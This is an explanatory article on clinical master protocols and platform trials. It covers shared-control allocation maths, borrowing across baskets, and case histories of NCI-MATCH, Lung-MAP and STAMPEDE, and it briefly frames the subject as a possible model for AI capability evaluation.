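# Master protocols and platform trials: adding and dropping arms under one agreed framework, and whether AI evaluation could do the same

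## What a master protocol is and how its trials differ

A master protocol is a single clinical trial plan for studying several treatments, several diseases, or both. Some master protocols let treatments join or leave while the trial is running, and trials run this way are called platform trials. The approach developed mainly in cancer research, and researchers turned to it again during the COVID-19 pandemic. It is useful because new treatments keep appearing after a trial has begun, and a new trial for each one takes years. People who test AI models for dangerous abilities have a similar problem, since a new kind of harm can come to light after they have settled their tests.

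### The ordinary two-arm trial

The usual clinical trial compares two arms, which are groups whose members all get the same treatment. Its investigators first write a protocol, the plan in which they fix who may take part, what treatment each participant gets, which outcomes they will measure and how they will analyse them. They then use randomisation, which means assigning participants to the arms by chance. One arm gets the new treatment, and the other, the control arm, gets either the current standard of care or a placebo, an inactive substitute. Because assignment is random, the arms should on average be alike in everything except the treatment, including traits that nobody thought to measure. Where they can, investigators also blind the trial, so that neither participants nor staff know who is getting which treatment.

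Chance can still make a drug that does nothing look effective, if healthier people happen to be assigned to its arm. Statisticians call this a false positive, or type I error, and design trials to hold its probability down, often to 5%. They also want high power, the probability of detecting a real effect, which rises with the number of participants. Many protocols provide for an interim analysis, a comparison of the arms before the trial formally ends. As *Considerations for the planning, conduct and reporting of clinical trials* (2024) explains, investigators may then stop early for efficacy, if the treatment has already shown a benefit, or for futility, if it is highly unlikely to show one later. Each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive, so investigators have to set the timing and the stopping rules beforehand.

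Outside bodies oversee drug trials. A regulator, which is a government agency, decides whether a trial may go ahead and, later, whether the drug may be sold. In the United States this is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). An ethics committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, reviews the protocol and consent documents to protect participants. A data monitoring committee, which is an independent group, reviews interim results and advises whether arms should continue.

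A two-arm trial addresses one question and then closes. *Platform trials* (Abbott, Watson and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers must then win new funding, write a new protocol, appoint new committees and build a new database for the next question, while every hospital repeats the paperwork and retrains its staff. A typical trial in perioperative medicine, the care of patients around surgery, takes five years to conduct and another two to publish, even though most of its procedures and infrastructure are nearly the same as the previous trial's.

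### Basket, umbrella and platform trials

Under a master protocol, researchers build the trial infrastructure once. The FDA's *Master Protocols for Drug and Biological Product Development* (2026), its current non-binding draft guidance, revised in June 2026, defines a master protocol as a protocol with multiple substudies, which may have different objectives but belong to one coordinated study. Each substudy evaluates one drug in one disease, condition or disease subtype, so testing ten drugs in one disease takes ten substudies, as does testing one drug in ten diseases.

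The substudies of a basket trial test one drug in different diseases or disease subtypes. The substudies of an umbrella trial test different drugs at the same time in a single disease. A platform trial tests several drugs in one or more diseases and continues as drugs enter and leave. A platform trial of several drugs in several diseases combines umbrella and basket elements.

Platform trials are easy to confuse with adaptive trials. *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials* (Bretz, Rantell and Koch) quotes a draft definition from the ICH, the international council through which regulators and drug companies agree on technical guidelines. Under that definition, an adaptive design allows for planned changes based on an interim analysis of data from the trial's own participants. Dropping a drug after a poor interim result fits the definition, but adding one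 because a company has just finished developing it does not, since the reason comes from outside the trial. Most platform trials do both, but *Recommendations for planning and conducting clinical trials with master protocol designs* (Batuca, del Álamo and colleagues, 2025) points out that adaptive design is not a defining feature of any of the three types of master protocol.

Later authors have taken much of this vocabulary from Woodcock and LaVange (2017), two FDA officials. In *Master Protocols to Study Multiple Therapies, Multiple Diseases, or Both*, they defined a master protocol as "one overarching protocol designed to answer multiple questions" and grouped umbrella, basket and platform trials under it. They were responding partly to precision medicine, where researchers were matching drugs to rare genetic subtypes of disease and had difficulty recruiting enough patients for a separate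 trial of each drug. Such trials predate the 2017 article. Park, Siden and colleagues (2019), in *Systematic review of basket trials, umbrella trials, and platform trials*, traced the first basket trial to 2001 and the first platform trial, the British prostate cancer trial STAMPEDE, to a 2005 proposal.

Published definitions differ. Batuca and colleagues, adapting Woodcock and LaVange, limit a platform trial to a single disease and have treatments enter and leave according to a decision algorithm. The FDA's 2026 definition allows several diseases and requires no algorithm. Park and colleagues tie basket and umbrella trials to biomarkers (measurable traits such as a gene mutation) or to other patient characteristics that predict who will respond, a condition the FDA does not impose. Authors also classify the same trial differently. Woodcock and LaVange call NCI-MATCH, an American trial that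 matches cancer drugs to tumour mutations, an umbrella trial, while *Master protocol trials in oncology* describes it as having aspects of both basket and umbrella trials.

Park and colleagues found 83 master protocols up to July 2019, of which 49 were basket, 18 umbrella and 16 platform trials. The FDA's looser definitions would probably have produced different totals. The European Medicines Agency's *Concept paper on platform trials* (2022) put clarifying the terminology first among the aims of the agency's planned paper on the subject. The FDA's definitions are easy to apply because they depend only on the number of drugs and diseases and whether drugs can be added or dropped.

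### The fixed core and the appendix

A platform trial can add a new treatment because its investigators divide the plan into layers. Abbott and colleagues describe a master protocol that applies to every participant and research question, with a separate appendix of rules for each treatment. Some trials use sub-protocols or sections for the same purpose.

The master protocol sets out the general entry conditions, a common set of outcomes and data, the procedures for consent, randomisation and safety reporting, and the governance arrangements. Unlike an ordinary protocol, it also allows treatments to join or leave during the trial. An appendix adds the specific research question, a description of the treatment, extra entry conditions, the outcomes for that question, any departures from the usual safety reporting, and the statistical methods, including the number of participants needed. To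 add a new drug, investigators write a new appendix and can leave most of the master protocol unchanged, though the addition still needs review.

Eligibility rules show how the master protocol and its drug-specific appendices work together. Suppose the master protocol admits any adult with the disease, but the appendix for one drug excludes people with poor kidney function because the drug can harm the kidneys. The randomisation system must then keep such a person out of that drug's arm while still allowing them to be assigned to the others. If the person is assigned to the control arm, the FDA recommends excluding them from the main comparison for that drug, because they could never have received it.

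Consent belongs in the core because its timing can bias comparisons with a shared control group. The FDA considers a trial of drugs A and B in which people are randomised to a substudy before they consent to its drug. If the people willing to try A differ from those willing to try B, the group on A no longer matches a control group pooled from both substudies. The agency therefore recommends that, before randomisation, participants consent to every arm they might join.

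Analysis is harder to divide among the appendices for each drug. Abbott and colleagues note that when each treatment has its own control group, the substudies can use different statistical methods, much as independent trials would. A shared control group leaves fewer options. Decisions about which control participants to count, and what proportion of new participants to assign to the control group, affect several drugs at once, so no single drug's appendix is a good place to make them.

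### Why a shared control saves participants

A shared control is a single comparison group for several treatments. Testing four drugs in separate two-arm trials, with 120 people per arm, requires eight arms and 960 people, half of whom get the control treatment. One trial with a shared control requires five arms and 600 people, and it still compares 120 people with 120 for each drug.

The FDA uses a trial of that size to show how investigators might gain more by enlarging the control arm. An equal split of 600 people puts 120 in each arm, so each comparison of a drug with the control involves 240. If investigators instead assign 200 of the 600 to the control and 100 to each drug, each comparison involves 300, because a person in the control arm counts in all four comparisons while a person on a drug counts in only one.

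A short calculation gives the best split. Let *N* be the total number of participants, *k* the number of drugs and *p* the share of participants in the control arm. The control arm then has *Np* people and each drug arm has *N*(1 − *p*)/*k*. The statistical uncertainty in the difference between two group averages, expressed as a variance, is proportional to one over the size of the first group plus one over the size of the second:

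*f*(*p*) = *k* / [*N*(1 − *p*)] + 1 / (*Np*)

The first term comes from the drug arm and grows as *p* rises. The second comes from the control arm and shrinks as *p* rises. Their sum is smallest where the slope of the curve is zero, which happens when

*k* / (1 − *p*)² = 1 / *p*²

Taking square roots and rearranging gives √*k* × *p* = 1 − *p*, and so *p* = 1 / (1 + √*k*). The remaining participants are divided equally among the *k* drugs, so each drug arm gets a share of *p*/√*k*. The control arm should therefore be √*k* times the size of each drug arm. With four drugs, √*k* is 2, so the control arm gets a third of the participants, which is 200, and each drug arm gets 100. With one drug, the formula gives an even split, as in an ordinary two-arm trial.

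The number of people per comparison slightly overstates the benefit of this rule. That number rises by a quarter, from 240 to 300, but precision improves by less, because comparing groups of unequal size yields less information per person than comparing equal groups. The table applies the same formula to four ways of dividing 600 people in a trial of four drugs. Variance is scaled so that an equal split with a shared control equals 100.

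| Design | People in each control group | People on each drug | People per comparison | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four separate two-arm trials | 75 | 75 | 150 | 160 |
| Shared control, equal split | 120 | 120 | 240 | 100 |
| Shared control, √*k* rule | 200 | 100 | 300 | 90 |
| Shared control, half of all participants | 300 | 75 | 375 | 100 |

Most of the improvement comes simply from sharing a control arm. The square-root rule reduces the variance by a further tenth. Enlarging the control arm further, to half of all participants, would cancel that reduction, even though each comparison would include 375 people.

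The rule assumes that all the drugs have the same effect, that outcomes vary equally in every arm, and that the drugs run side by side for the whole trial. Platform trials break the last assumption. When a third drug joins two others, investigators following the rule change the ratio from √2:1:1 to √3:1:1:1. This lowers the control arm's share of new participants from about 41% to 37%, and analysts then have to allow for the change. The FDA notes that the best ratio may depend on how far the drugs' evaluation periods overlap. Participants also have a reason to like the arrangement, because with four drugs under the square-root rule they have a one in three chance of getting the control treatment, compared with one in two in the usual two-arm trial.

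Basket trials mostly miss out on these savings. Of the 49 that Park and colleagues found, 44 had no control group or randomisation.

Sharing staff, sites and systems also saves time and money. Abbott and colleagues cite an estimate, based on data from STAMPEDE, that testing ten treatments in conventional trials would increase the cumulative duration by 312% and the cost by 58%, compared with a platform trial. Those figures also include savings from closing unpromising arms early, so they are little help in estimating how much the shared control contributes by itself.

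### What the arrangement costs

A master protocol takes more work at the start, and its savings come later. Woodcock and LaVange warn that building the infrastructure, getting all the parties to agree and working out a complex design can make start-up considerably longer than for a single-purpose trial. In an epidemic, that delay can end the project. Park and colleagues report that a platform trial for the 2014 West African Ebola outbreak closed because its organisers could not launch it in time. PREVAIL II, another Ebola trial, did start, and its design allowed for new treatments, but the epidemic subsided and the investigators stopped after evaluating only one.

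Coordination is a continuing burden. Companies with potentially competing products must agree on data use, publication rights and the timing of regulatory submissions before the trial begins. Batuca and colleagues recommend a non-profit organisation as sponsor, the body responsible for the trial, partly to keep commercial rivalry out of decisions about it. Public or charitable money typically pays for the common infrastructure while each company pays for its own arm, which requires complicated costings and contracts. Some of the burden also falls on hospitals. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Industry, patient groups seek changes to FDA's revised master protocols guidance*, reports that a group representing trial sites questioned how practical the FDA's draft guidance would be for sites' day-to-day operations.

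One substudy's results can also hint at another's. The FDA gives the example of two drugs that enter a trial together, each due for final analysis after a set number of deaths. If the first drug reaches that number and proves better than the control, an observer can infer that the second drug, with fewer deaths so far, is probably better too. Doctors and patients who draw that inference may change their behaviour before the second comparison is complete. Sharing a control also makes the comparisons statistically dependent, since a control arm that does badly by chance makes every drug look better.

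Blinding becomes harder with each drug that differs in form or schedule. To fully hide who is getting what in a trial of three such drugs against placebo, investigators must give each participant either three placebos or one drug and two placebos. A simpler alternative is partial blinding, in which participants know which drug's substudy they are in but not whether they are getting the drug or its matching placebo. Investigators then pool the placebo groups into a shared control. In the 600-person example, each of the four substudies would have 100 people on the drug and 50 on its placebo, with 200 in the pooled control. If people on a placebo injection report their symptoms differently from people on a placebo pill, the pooled comparison is biased. Comparing each drug with its own placebo removes that bias but doubles the variance, because each comparison has only 50 controls.

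An open-label trial, in which everyone knows who receives which treatment, avoids this problem. The FDA accepts such trials as adequate evidence only in rare circumstances, for instance when blinding is highly impractical and the outcome is objective and unlikely to change because participants know their treatment. Yet of the 14 platform trials for which Park and colleagues could find the information, 12 were open-label.

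## Basket and umbrella trials in cancer: vemurafenib, NCI-MATCH and Lung-MAP

A single gene mutation can occur in many cancers but be rare in most of them. About half of skin melanomas carry a V600 mutation in the gene BRAF, which leaves a growth signal permanently switched on. The drug vemurafenib blocks the faulty protein and shrinks the tumours of about half the melanoma patients who have the mutation. The mutation also occurs in lung, bowel, thyroid and other cancers, but in more than half of these cancers fewer than 5% of patients have it, which made it difficult to run a separate trial for each.

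### One drug, one mutation, many cancers

Hyman, Puzanov and colleagues (2015), in *Vemurafenib in Multiple Nonmelanoma Cancers with BRAF V600 Mutations*, reported a basket trial that enrolled 122 patients at 23 centres. The trial had six baskets for named cancers, a seventh for patients with other cancers, and no control group. The investigators judged the drug by its response rate, the share of patients whose tumours disappeared or shrank by a set amount, usually at least 30% in diameter. They treated 15% as a low rate and 45% as a high one, and planned for 7, 13 or 19 patients per basket, depending on interim results.

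| Cancer | Treatment | Patients assessed | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-small-cell lung cancer | Vemurafenib | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Erdheim–Chester disease or Langerhans' cell histiocytosis (two related rare diseases) | Vemurafenib | 14 | 6 | 43% |
| Anaplastic thyroid cancer | Vemurafenib | 7 | 2 | 29% |
| Bile duct cancer | Vemurafenib | 8 | 1 | 12% |
| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib | 10 | 0 | 0% |
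| Colorectal cancer | Vemurafenib and cetuximab | 26 | 1 | 4% |

The numbers are small, so the 95% confidence interval for lung cancer (the range of true response rates reasonably compatible with the result) runs from 20% to 67%. Still, the gap between lung and colorectal cancer is unlikely to be due to chance. If the drug had worked equally well in both, the probability of all eight responses falling among the lung patients would have been just under 2%. An earlier trial had also found little activity in colorectal cancer. When the investigators enlarged the lung basket to 62 patients, the response rate stayed roughly the same, at about 37%, according to *Research Progress of Targeted Therapy for BRAF Mutation*.

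The likely explanation is that the same mutation sits in different kinds of cell. Laboratory work suggested that when vemurafenib blocks BRAF in colorectal tumours, the cells respond by activating EGFR, a surface receptor that also passes on growth signals. The investigators amended the protocol during the trial to add cetuximab, an antibody against EGFR. Only one of 26 patients responded, although about half had some tumour shrinkage. Of the 27 patients who received the combination, 12 had already been treated with an EGFR antibody.

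The investigators also changed the baskets according to how many patients enrolled. Enough patients with thyroid cancer and with the two rare diseases joined the seventh basket, the one for all other cancers, that the investigators gave each group its own basket. Only one patient joined the breast cancer basket and few joined those for ovarian cancer and myeloma, so the investigators moved these patients into the seventh basket.

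### Borrowing information across baskets

When baskets are small, statisticians are tempted to use results from one cancer to estimate the drug's effect in another, which they call borrowing. *A comparison of Bayesian information borrowing methods in basket trials* uses the vemurafenib trial as its motivating example because the plan called for 13 patients per basket and the thyroid basket had seven.

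Separate analysis involves no borrowing, so each estimate is only as good as its own handful of patients. Full pooling treats all the patients as one group. Adding up the five vemurafenib-only rows in the table gives 17 responses among 58 patients, or 29%, which is a poor guide to either lung or colorectal cancer. Between these extremes are hierarchical models, which assume that the true rates in different cancers vary around a common average. In a simple version, the estimate for one basket is

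estimate = *w* × (the basket's own rate) + (1 − *w*) × (the average rate)

*w* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *σ*²)

Here *σ*² is the variance that chance alone would produce between baskets of this size, and *τ*² is the variance of the true rates. Analysts can estimate *τ*² by subtracting *σ*² from the observed variance between baskets. If the baskets differ no more than chance would produce, *τ*² and *w* are near zero and the model pools almost completely. If they differ a great deal, *w* approaches one and the model estimates each basket's rate almost entirely from its own data. Bayesian versions allow for uncertainty about *τ*², but they also pool less when the baskets differ more.

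Suppose a drug has a true response rate of 40% in each of five cancers, and a trial with ten patients per cancer records 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 responses. The observed rates have a variance of 0.025, and chance alone would produce 0.024. That leaves 0.001 for *τ*², so *w* is 0.04. For the cancer with two responses, the model estimates a rate of 39%. A separate analysis of that cancer would have given 20%, which might have led the investigators to abandon a useful drug.

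Now suppose the drug works in four of the cancers, again with a 40% response rate, and not at all in the fifth. The five groups have 5, 4, 4, 3 and 0 responses, an average response rate of 32%. The observed variance is 0.037, chance accounts for 0.022, and *w* is 0.41. Nobody with the fifth cancer responded, but the model's estimate of its response rate is 19%, which is above the 15% that the vemurafenib investigators considered low.

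| True effect of the drug | True rate in the cancer with fewest responses | Separate analysis | Hierarchical model | Full pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in all five cancers | 40% | 20% | 39% | 40% |
| None in one of the five | 0% | 0% | 19% | 32% |

The model did detect a difference in the second case and borrowed less. But five baskets of ten patients contain too little information about how much the true rates vary to detect this reliably enough to protect the fifth cancer.

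In its 2026 draft guidance, the FDA says separate analyses may be the most appropriate choice in many basket trials because they minimise bias. It allows borrowing information between substudies where there is enough scientific justification, based on how similar the diseases are, how similarly the drug should act in them and whether the substudies measure the same outcomes. It says sponsors should fix the method in advance and work out how often it would lead to wrong conclusions if the drug worked in only some of the diseases. Even when the main test pools all patients, the agency wants an estimate for each disease. It expects less borrowing where a substudy will be the only adequate trial in its population. Vemurafenib in colorectal cancer would have been difficult to judge by these criteria, because the shared mutation and plausible mechanism would have looked like a good justification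 for borrowing before the trial.

### NCI-MATCH: screening centrally and adding arms

NCI-MATCH applied the basket idea to many drugs at once. The US National Cancer Institute and the ECOG-ACRIN Cancer Research Group opened it in August 2015 with ten arms, each pairing a drug with a mutation. Patients with almost any advanced cancer that had resisted standard treatment could have a biopsy, and hospitals sent the tissue to a central laboratory for processing. Four laboratories then ran the same 143-gene test. A computer tool proposed an arm based on the mutation, and a team of doctors and laboratory scientists reviewed every case. Each arm excluded cancers in which researchers already knew whether its drug worked.

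All the arms followed one statistical plan, with no control group. The target for each arm was to treat 35 patients, of whom 31 were expected to be analysable. Five responses among 31 patients, or 16%, counted as a signal worth pursuing.

The protocol included an early pause to check whether the system worked. The National Cancer Institute's *Interim Analysis of the NCI-MATCH Trial* (2016) records that the organisers had expected about 50 patients a month and registered 795 in three months. They paused enrolment on 11 November 2015. The laboratories had successfully tested tumours from 645 patients, of whom 56 had a mutation that matched an arm, 33 were eligible for assignment and 16 started treatment. Most of the mutations were much rarer than the organisers had estimated from existing databases.

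The organisers had intended to resume enrolment in January. BioCentury's *NCI-Match extends pause in enrollment* (2016) reported that they needed until April or May to expand the laboratories, add arms and finish their review. The trial reopened on 31 May 2016 with 24 arms, after a pause of more than six months. By then the organisers had raised the screening target from 3,000 patients to 5,000 (later 6,000), increased laboratory capacity to 100 patients a week and begun accepting tumour samples up to six months old.

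The extra arms gave more patients a treatment. O'Dwyer, Gray and colleagues (2023) report in *The NCI-MATCH trial* that about 8% of patients were assigned to an arm in the early phase (the interim analysis had counted 5%) and 17.8% across the whole of central screening. In *Molecular Landscape and Actionable Alterations in a Genomically Guided Cancer Clinical Trial*, Flaherty, Gray and colleagues (2020) report that 37.6% of patients had a mutation that a drug might target. Exclusions for other mutations, earlier treatments and particular cancers reduced this to 26.4%. Nearly a third of these remaining patients missed out, leaving 17.8%, because arms were not available when they needed them. Often the arms were full or had taken as many patients with that cancer as the plan allowed.

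NCI-MATCH eventually grew to 38 arms. Of the 27 that O'Dwyer and colleagues had results for, seven met their goal. If every drug had a true response rate of 5% or less, which the trial treated as inactive, chance would have produced about one success at most, so the trial found real but modest signals. Across all 27 arms, 79 of 765 patients responded, about 10%, and no successful arm approached the response rates of the best targeted drugs.

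The arms also differed in whether a drug matched to a mutation worked across cancer types, the question the vemurafenib trial had raised. One arm combined a BRAF inhibitor, dabrafenib, with trametinib, which blocks the next step in the same signalling chain. Eleven of 29 patients responded, across a wide range of cancers, and this helped the combination win FDA approval in 2022 for tumours with the V600 mutation, regardless of where they began. In two arms for mutations in another gene, AKT, responses occurred largely in breast and gynaecological cancers.

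### Lung-MAP: when standard care changed

Lung-MAP was an umbrella trial in squamous non-small-cell lung cancer that had resisted chemotherapy. SWOG, an American cancer research network, opened it in June 2014. Patients all had the same genetic test. Those with a relevant mutation joined a substudy of a drug matched to it, and the rest joined a "non-match" substudy.

Lung-MAP's organisers designed its five original substudies as randomised trials of roughly 300 to 400 patients each, large enough to support FDA approval. In four of them the control was docetaxel, a chemotherapy drug that was then standard treatment. In March 2015 the FDA approved nivolumab, an immunotherapy that helps the immune system attack tumours, for the same type of lung cancer. *Application of PD-1 Blockade in Cancer Immunotherapy* reports that patients on nivolumab lived a median of 9.2 months, against 6.0 months on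 docetaxel. Docetaxel was no longer the standard treatment, so the four comparisons against it had lost their purpose.

*On the design, conduct and lessons learned from Lung-MAP (SWOG S1400)* (Redman, Papadimitrakopoulou and colleagues, 2020) gives the dates of the changes that followed.

| Date | Change | Time since nivolumab's approval |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May 2015 | Docetaxel arm of the non-match substudy closes. The trial admits patients who have had several earlier treatments and allows genetic testing before the current treatment fails. | Under 3 months |
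| 18 December 2015 | Docetaxel arms of three matched substudies close. A new non-match substudy opens with nivolumab as the control. The trial stops admitting less fit patients. | 9 months |
| 2 October 2017 | A non-match substudy opens for patients whose cancer has progressed despite immunotherapy. | About 2½ years |
| 28 January 2019 | The original screening protocol closes. A new one covers all types of non-small-cell lung cancer and gives more attention to resistance to immunotherapy. | Almost 4 years |

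The December 2015 revision turned the three matched substudies into single-arm trials with response rate instead of survival as the main outcome, and cut their enrolment targets from between 302 and 400 patients to between 40 and 59. A good result could no longer show that a drug was better than standard care. It could support approval only if responses were unusually frequent and lasting; otherwise the company would need a new randomised trial.

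The entry rules were slower to adapt to changes in treatment. More and more patients had already had immunotherapy, and until October 2017 those without a matching mutation had no substudy to join. Of the 749 patients who received an assignment but never entered a substudy, 338 stayed out because none was available. One of the two groups in the substudy that opened in 2017 required chemotherapy followed by immunotherapy alone. That group closed early in 2020, partly because few patients still had their treatments in that order.

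None of the targeted drugs proved useful. Only 10 of 143 patients responded to them, and five of the six matched substudies closed at an interim analysis for lack of activity. Redman and colleagues argue that the trial at least kept researchers from pursuing these targets in this cancer for longer. That is reasonable, although the redesign had by then removed the comparison with standard care that would have made the negative results more conclusive.

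### Adding a substudy and changing the core

A new NCI-MATCH arm had its own drug and list of qualifying mutations, but took its outcome measure, sample size and threshold for success from the common plan. Existing arms could continue unchanged. O'Dwyer and colleagues say opening an arm still sometimes took nearly a year, even with one central ethics committee. They attribute the delays to problems with drug supply, waits for early safety results, protocol writing, staff training and reviews at individual hospitals.

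Lung-MAP's main redesign was no slower, taking nine months. But a delay in opening an NCI-MATCH arm affected only the patients who might have joined it, whereas the loss of docetaxel as a standard treatment disrupted four comparisons already in progress. By then, the investigators had assigned 56 patients to docetaxel, too few to complete any of the four comparisons.

SWOG had organised the trial so that its substudies could run independently. *A Biomarker-Driven Master Protocol for Previously Treated Squamous Cell Lung Cancer (Lung-MAP)* (2020) puts drug information and treatment plans in separate attachments and lets each substudy open and close on its own. SWOG's *S1400 Version Control Protocol* lists the current version of every document, so staff can revise one substudy without reissuing the others. When development of rilotumumab ended in November 2014, only the substudy testing it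 had to close. This separation did not help when nivolumab replaced docetaxel as the standard treatment, because four substudies had all relied on docetaxel remaining the standard.

Some changes to a core do much less damage. In 2017 the NCI-MATCH investigators stopped screening patients in their own laboratories and began accepting results from outside laboratories, in a network that grew to 30. This affected every arm, but none had to start again, because each still tested whether tumours with a given mutation shrank on a given drug. The central laboratories rechecked the outside results, but some patients had to be left out of the analysis because too little of their tissue remained.

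The control treatment in a platform trial can change if one of the trial's drugs works well enough to become part of the control arm. The remaining drugs are then compared with a stronger treatment, which changes the question the trial answers. Investigators may have to show that a drug is no worse than the control, rather than better. They must also recalculate how many participants they need and decide how to combine data from before and after the change. The FDA asks sponsors to obtain its agreement before they change the control treatment.

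## STAMPEDE: adding treatments to a prostate cancer trial over two decades

STAMPEDE, the British prostate cancer trial, changed its control treatment repeatedly without restarting. Love, Cafferty and colleagues (2022) count five updates to its standard of care in *Practical guidance for running late-phase platform protocols for clinical trials*, most of them prompted at least partly by STAMPEDE's own results. The trial opened in October 2005 for men with advanced prostate cancer who were starting long-term hormone therapy, which deprives the tumour of testosterone and had been the standard treatment since the 1940s. The investigators wanted to know whether adding a second treatment at that point would help men live longer.

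### Five treatments and a series of hurdles

The trial began with five research arms and a control arm that received hormone therapy alone. Three research arms each added one drug to hormone therapy, either docetaxel, zoledronic acid (a bone-protecting drug) or celecoxib (an anti-inflammatory). The other two added zoledronic acid together with either docetaxel or celecoxib. The investigators compared each research arm only with the control. They assigned two men to the control arm for every one assigned to a given research arm, close to the ratio of √5 (about 2.24) that the square-root rule gives for five treatments.

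Survival takes a long time to measure, so the investigators used a faster outcome to decide which arms should keep recruiting. This is a multi-arm multi-stage design. *Designs for clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes based on stopping guidelines* (Royston, Barthel and colleagues, 2011) traces it to a 2003 proposal for trials in which only treatments that beat the control by a set margin would go on to a second stage.

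The early outcome in STAMPEDE was failure-free survival, the time until the cancer progresses or the patient dies of it. Progression includes a specified rise in PSA, a protein in the blood that doctors use to track prostate cancer. The investigators expected half the control patients to reach this point within two years, and half to have died within four. Sydes, Parmar and colleagues explain in *Issues in applying multi-arm multi-stage methodology to a clinical trial* (2009) that the design assumes a treatment with no effect on failure-free survival will have no effect on overall survival. A treatment that improves failure-free survival may not extend life, so only overall survival could show that a treatment worked. The assumption is weakest for a drug that mainly prevents deaths from other causes, such as heart disease, because failure-free survival does not count them.

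The investigators measured both outcomes with a hazard ratio, which is the rate of events in the research arm divided by the rate in the control arm. They aimed to detect a ratio of 0.75. If half the control patients were alive after five years, a ratio of 0.75 would mean that about 60% of patients in the research arm were alive.

| Stage | Outcome | Events in control arm that trigger the analysis | One-sided significance level | Power | Hazard ratio needed to continue |
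|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure-free survival | 114 | 50% | 95% | 1.00 |
| 2 | Failure-free survival | 215 | 25% | 95% | 0.92 |
| 3 | Failure-free survival | 334 | 10% | 95% | 0.89 |
| 4 | Overall survival | 400 | 2.5% | 90% | Final analysis |

The investigators used specialised software to set these thresholds, but a short formula comes close. If the control arm has had *e* events and the treatment does nothing, a research arm half the size will have had about *e*/2. The variance of the logarithm of the hazard ratio is then roughly 1/*e* + 2/*e*, or 3/*e*, which gives

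threshold = exp(−*z* × √(3/*e*))

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to the significance level. At the second stage *z* is 0.67 and *e* is 215, and the formula gives 0.92. At the first stage *z* is zero, so an arm only had to do no worse than the control.

These early hurdles are deliberately low. A useless drug has an even chance of clearing the first, but a drug that truly achieves a hazard ratio of 0.75 has a 95% chance of clearing each one. Letting a useless drug through uses up time and patients, but the final analysis will probably catch it, whereas a good drug that the trial drops may never be tested again. Over all four stages, the investigators put the power at 83% and the probability of a false positive for any one treatment at 1.3%.

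### How recruitment to celecoxib stopped

*Flexible trial design in practice* (Sydes, Parmar and colleagues, 2012) describes the first two interim analyses. The first, in March 2010, led to no changes. For the second, statisticians froze the data on 1 February 2011, when 2,043 men had joined and 209 events had occurred in the control arm. Celecoxib's hazard ratio was 0.98, but it needed to be 0.92 or lower. On 31 March, the data monitoring committee recommended stopping recruitment to both arms containing celecoxib, and the trial's steering committee agreed on 6 April.

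By that afternoon, staff had stopped assigning men to either arm and had emailed every hospital. They phoned the lead investigators the next day. They had already drafted versions of the patient information sheet for different possible decisions, and hospitals could use the new version or cross out the irrelevant passages by hand. None of this needed new approval, because early stopping was part of the approved design. A few hospitals asked why they were using documents that did not seem to have been approved, and staff referred them to a regulator's letter that they had circulated beforehand. Recruitment hardly changed, with 47 men joining in the four full weeks before the decision and 42 in the four after it.

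A modest benefit from celecoxib was still possible, since the formula above gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.78 to 1.24 around 0.98. But the steering committee judged the evidence of benefit too weak to justify the risk of side effects and advised men already taking the drug to stop. It also withheld the results for celecoxib combined with zoledronic acid because other arms containing zoledronic acid were still recruiting. The investigators continued to follow the men in both closed arms and later published their long-term survival in *Adding Celecoxib With or Without Zoledronic Acid for Hormone-Naïve Prostate Cancer*.

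### Abiraterone turns the trial into a platform

By the time celecoxib closed, the investigators had spent a year preparing to add another drug, abiraterone, which blocks an enzyme that the body and the tumour use to make testosterone and related hormones. In April 2011 its manufacturer, Janssen, published a trial in which the drug extended the lives of men with late-stage disease by about four months. The STAMPEDE investigators thought it might do more good if men took it from the start of hormone therapy, and they opened an abiraterone arm on 15 November 2011.

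In *Adding a treatment arm to an ongoing clinical trial*, Cohen, Todd and colleagues (2015) searched the literature and contacted trial units, and found only eight confirmatory trials that had added an arm.

The new arm had the same target, hurdles and outcomes as the original ones, but the investigators assigned equal numbers of men to abiraterone and to the control. They did this because the original arms would soon finish recruiting, leaving only those two, and an even split is more efficient for two arms. The investigators compared abiraterone only with control patients who joined on or after the day its arm opened.

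### What the trial found

The table gives the main survival results. The last two rows cover only men whose cancer had spread to other parts of the body.

| Treatment added to standard care | Recruitment | Men on treatment / control | Hazard ratio for death (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoledronic acid | 2005–2013 | 593 / 1,184 | 0.94 (0.79–1.11) |
| Docetaxel | 2005–2013 | 592 / 1,184 | 0.78 (0.66–0.93) |
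| Docetaxel and zoledronic acid | 2005–2013 | 593 / 1,184 | 0.82 (0.69–0.97) |
| Abiraterone | 2011–2014 | 960 / 957 | 0.63 (0.52–0.76) |
| Abiraterone and enzalutamide | 2014–2016 | 462 / 454 | 0.65 (0.55–0.77) |
| Metformin | 2016–2023 | 936 / 938 | 0.91 (0.80–1.03) |

*Addition of docetaxel, zoledronic acid, or both to first-line long-term hormone therapy* (James, Sydes and colleagues, 2016) reported the first three results. Median survival was 81 months with docetaxel and 71 months without it, but 52% of the men on docetaxel had severe side effects, compared with 32% of the controls. Zoledronic acid stayed in the trial through all three interim analyses but then showed no clear effect on survival.

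*Abiraterone for Prostate Cancer Not Previously Treated with Hormone Therapy* (James, de Bono and colleagues, 2017) reported the abiraterone result a year later. After three years, 83% of the men on abiraterone were alive, compared with 76% of the controls. The hazard ratio for treatment failure, the early outcome, was 0.29, a much larger effect than the 0.63 for death. The early outcome therefore correctly indicated a benefit but overstated its size, which is acceptable in a measure that investigators use only to drop arms.

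Docetaxel's success changed standard care in the middle of the trial, as nivolumab's approval had done in Lung-MAP. The change did much less damage to STAMPEDE, because most of its treatments were additions to standard care, while Lung-MAP's drugs were alternatives to it. From December 2015, the investigators allowed men in either arm to have docetaxel as well.

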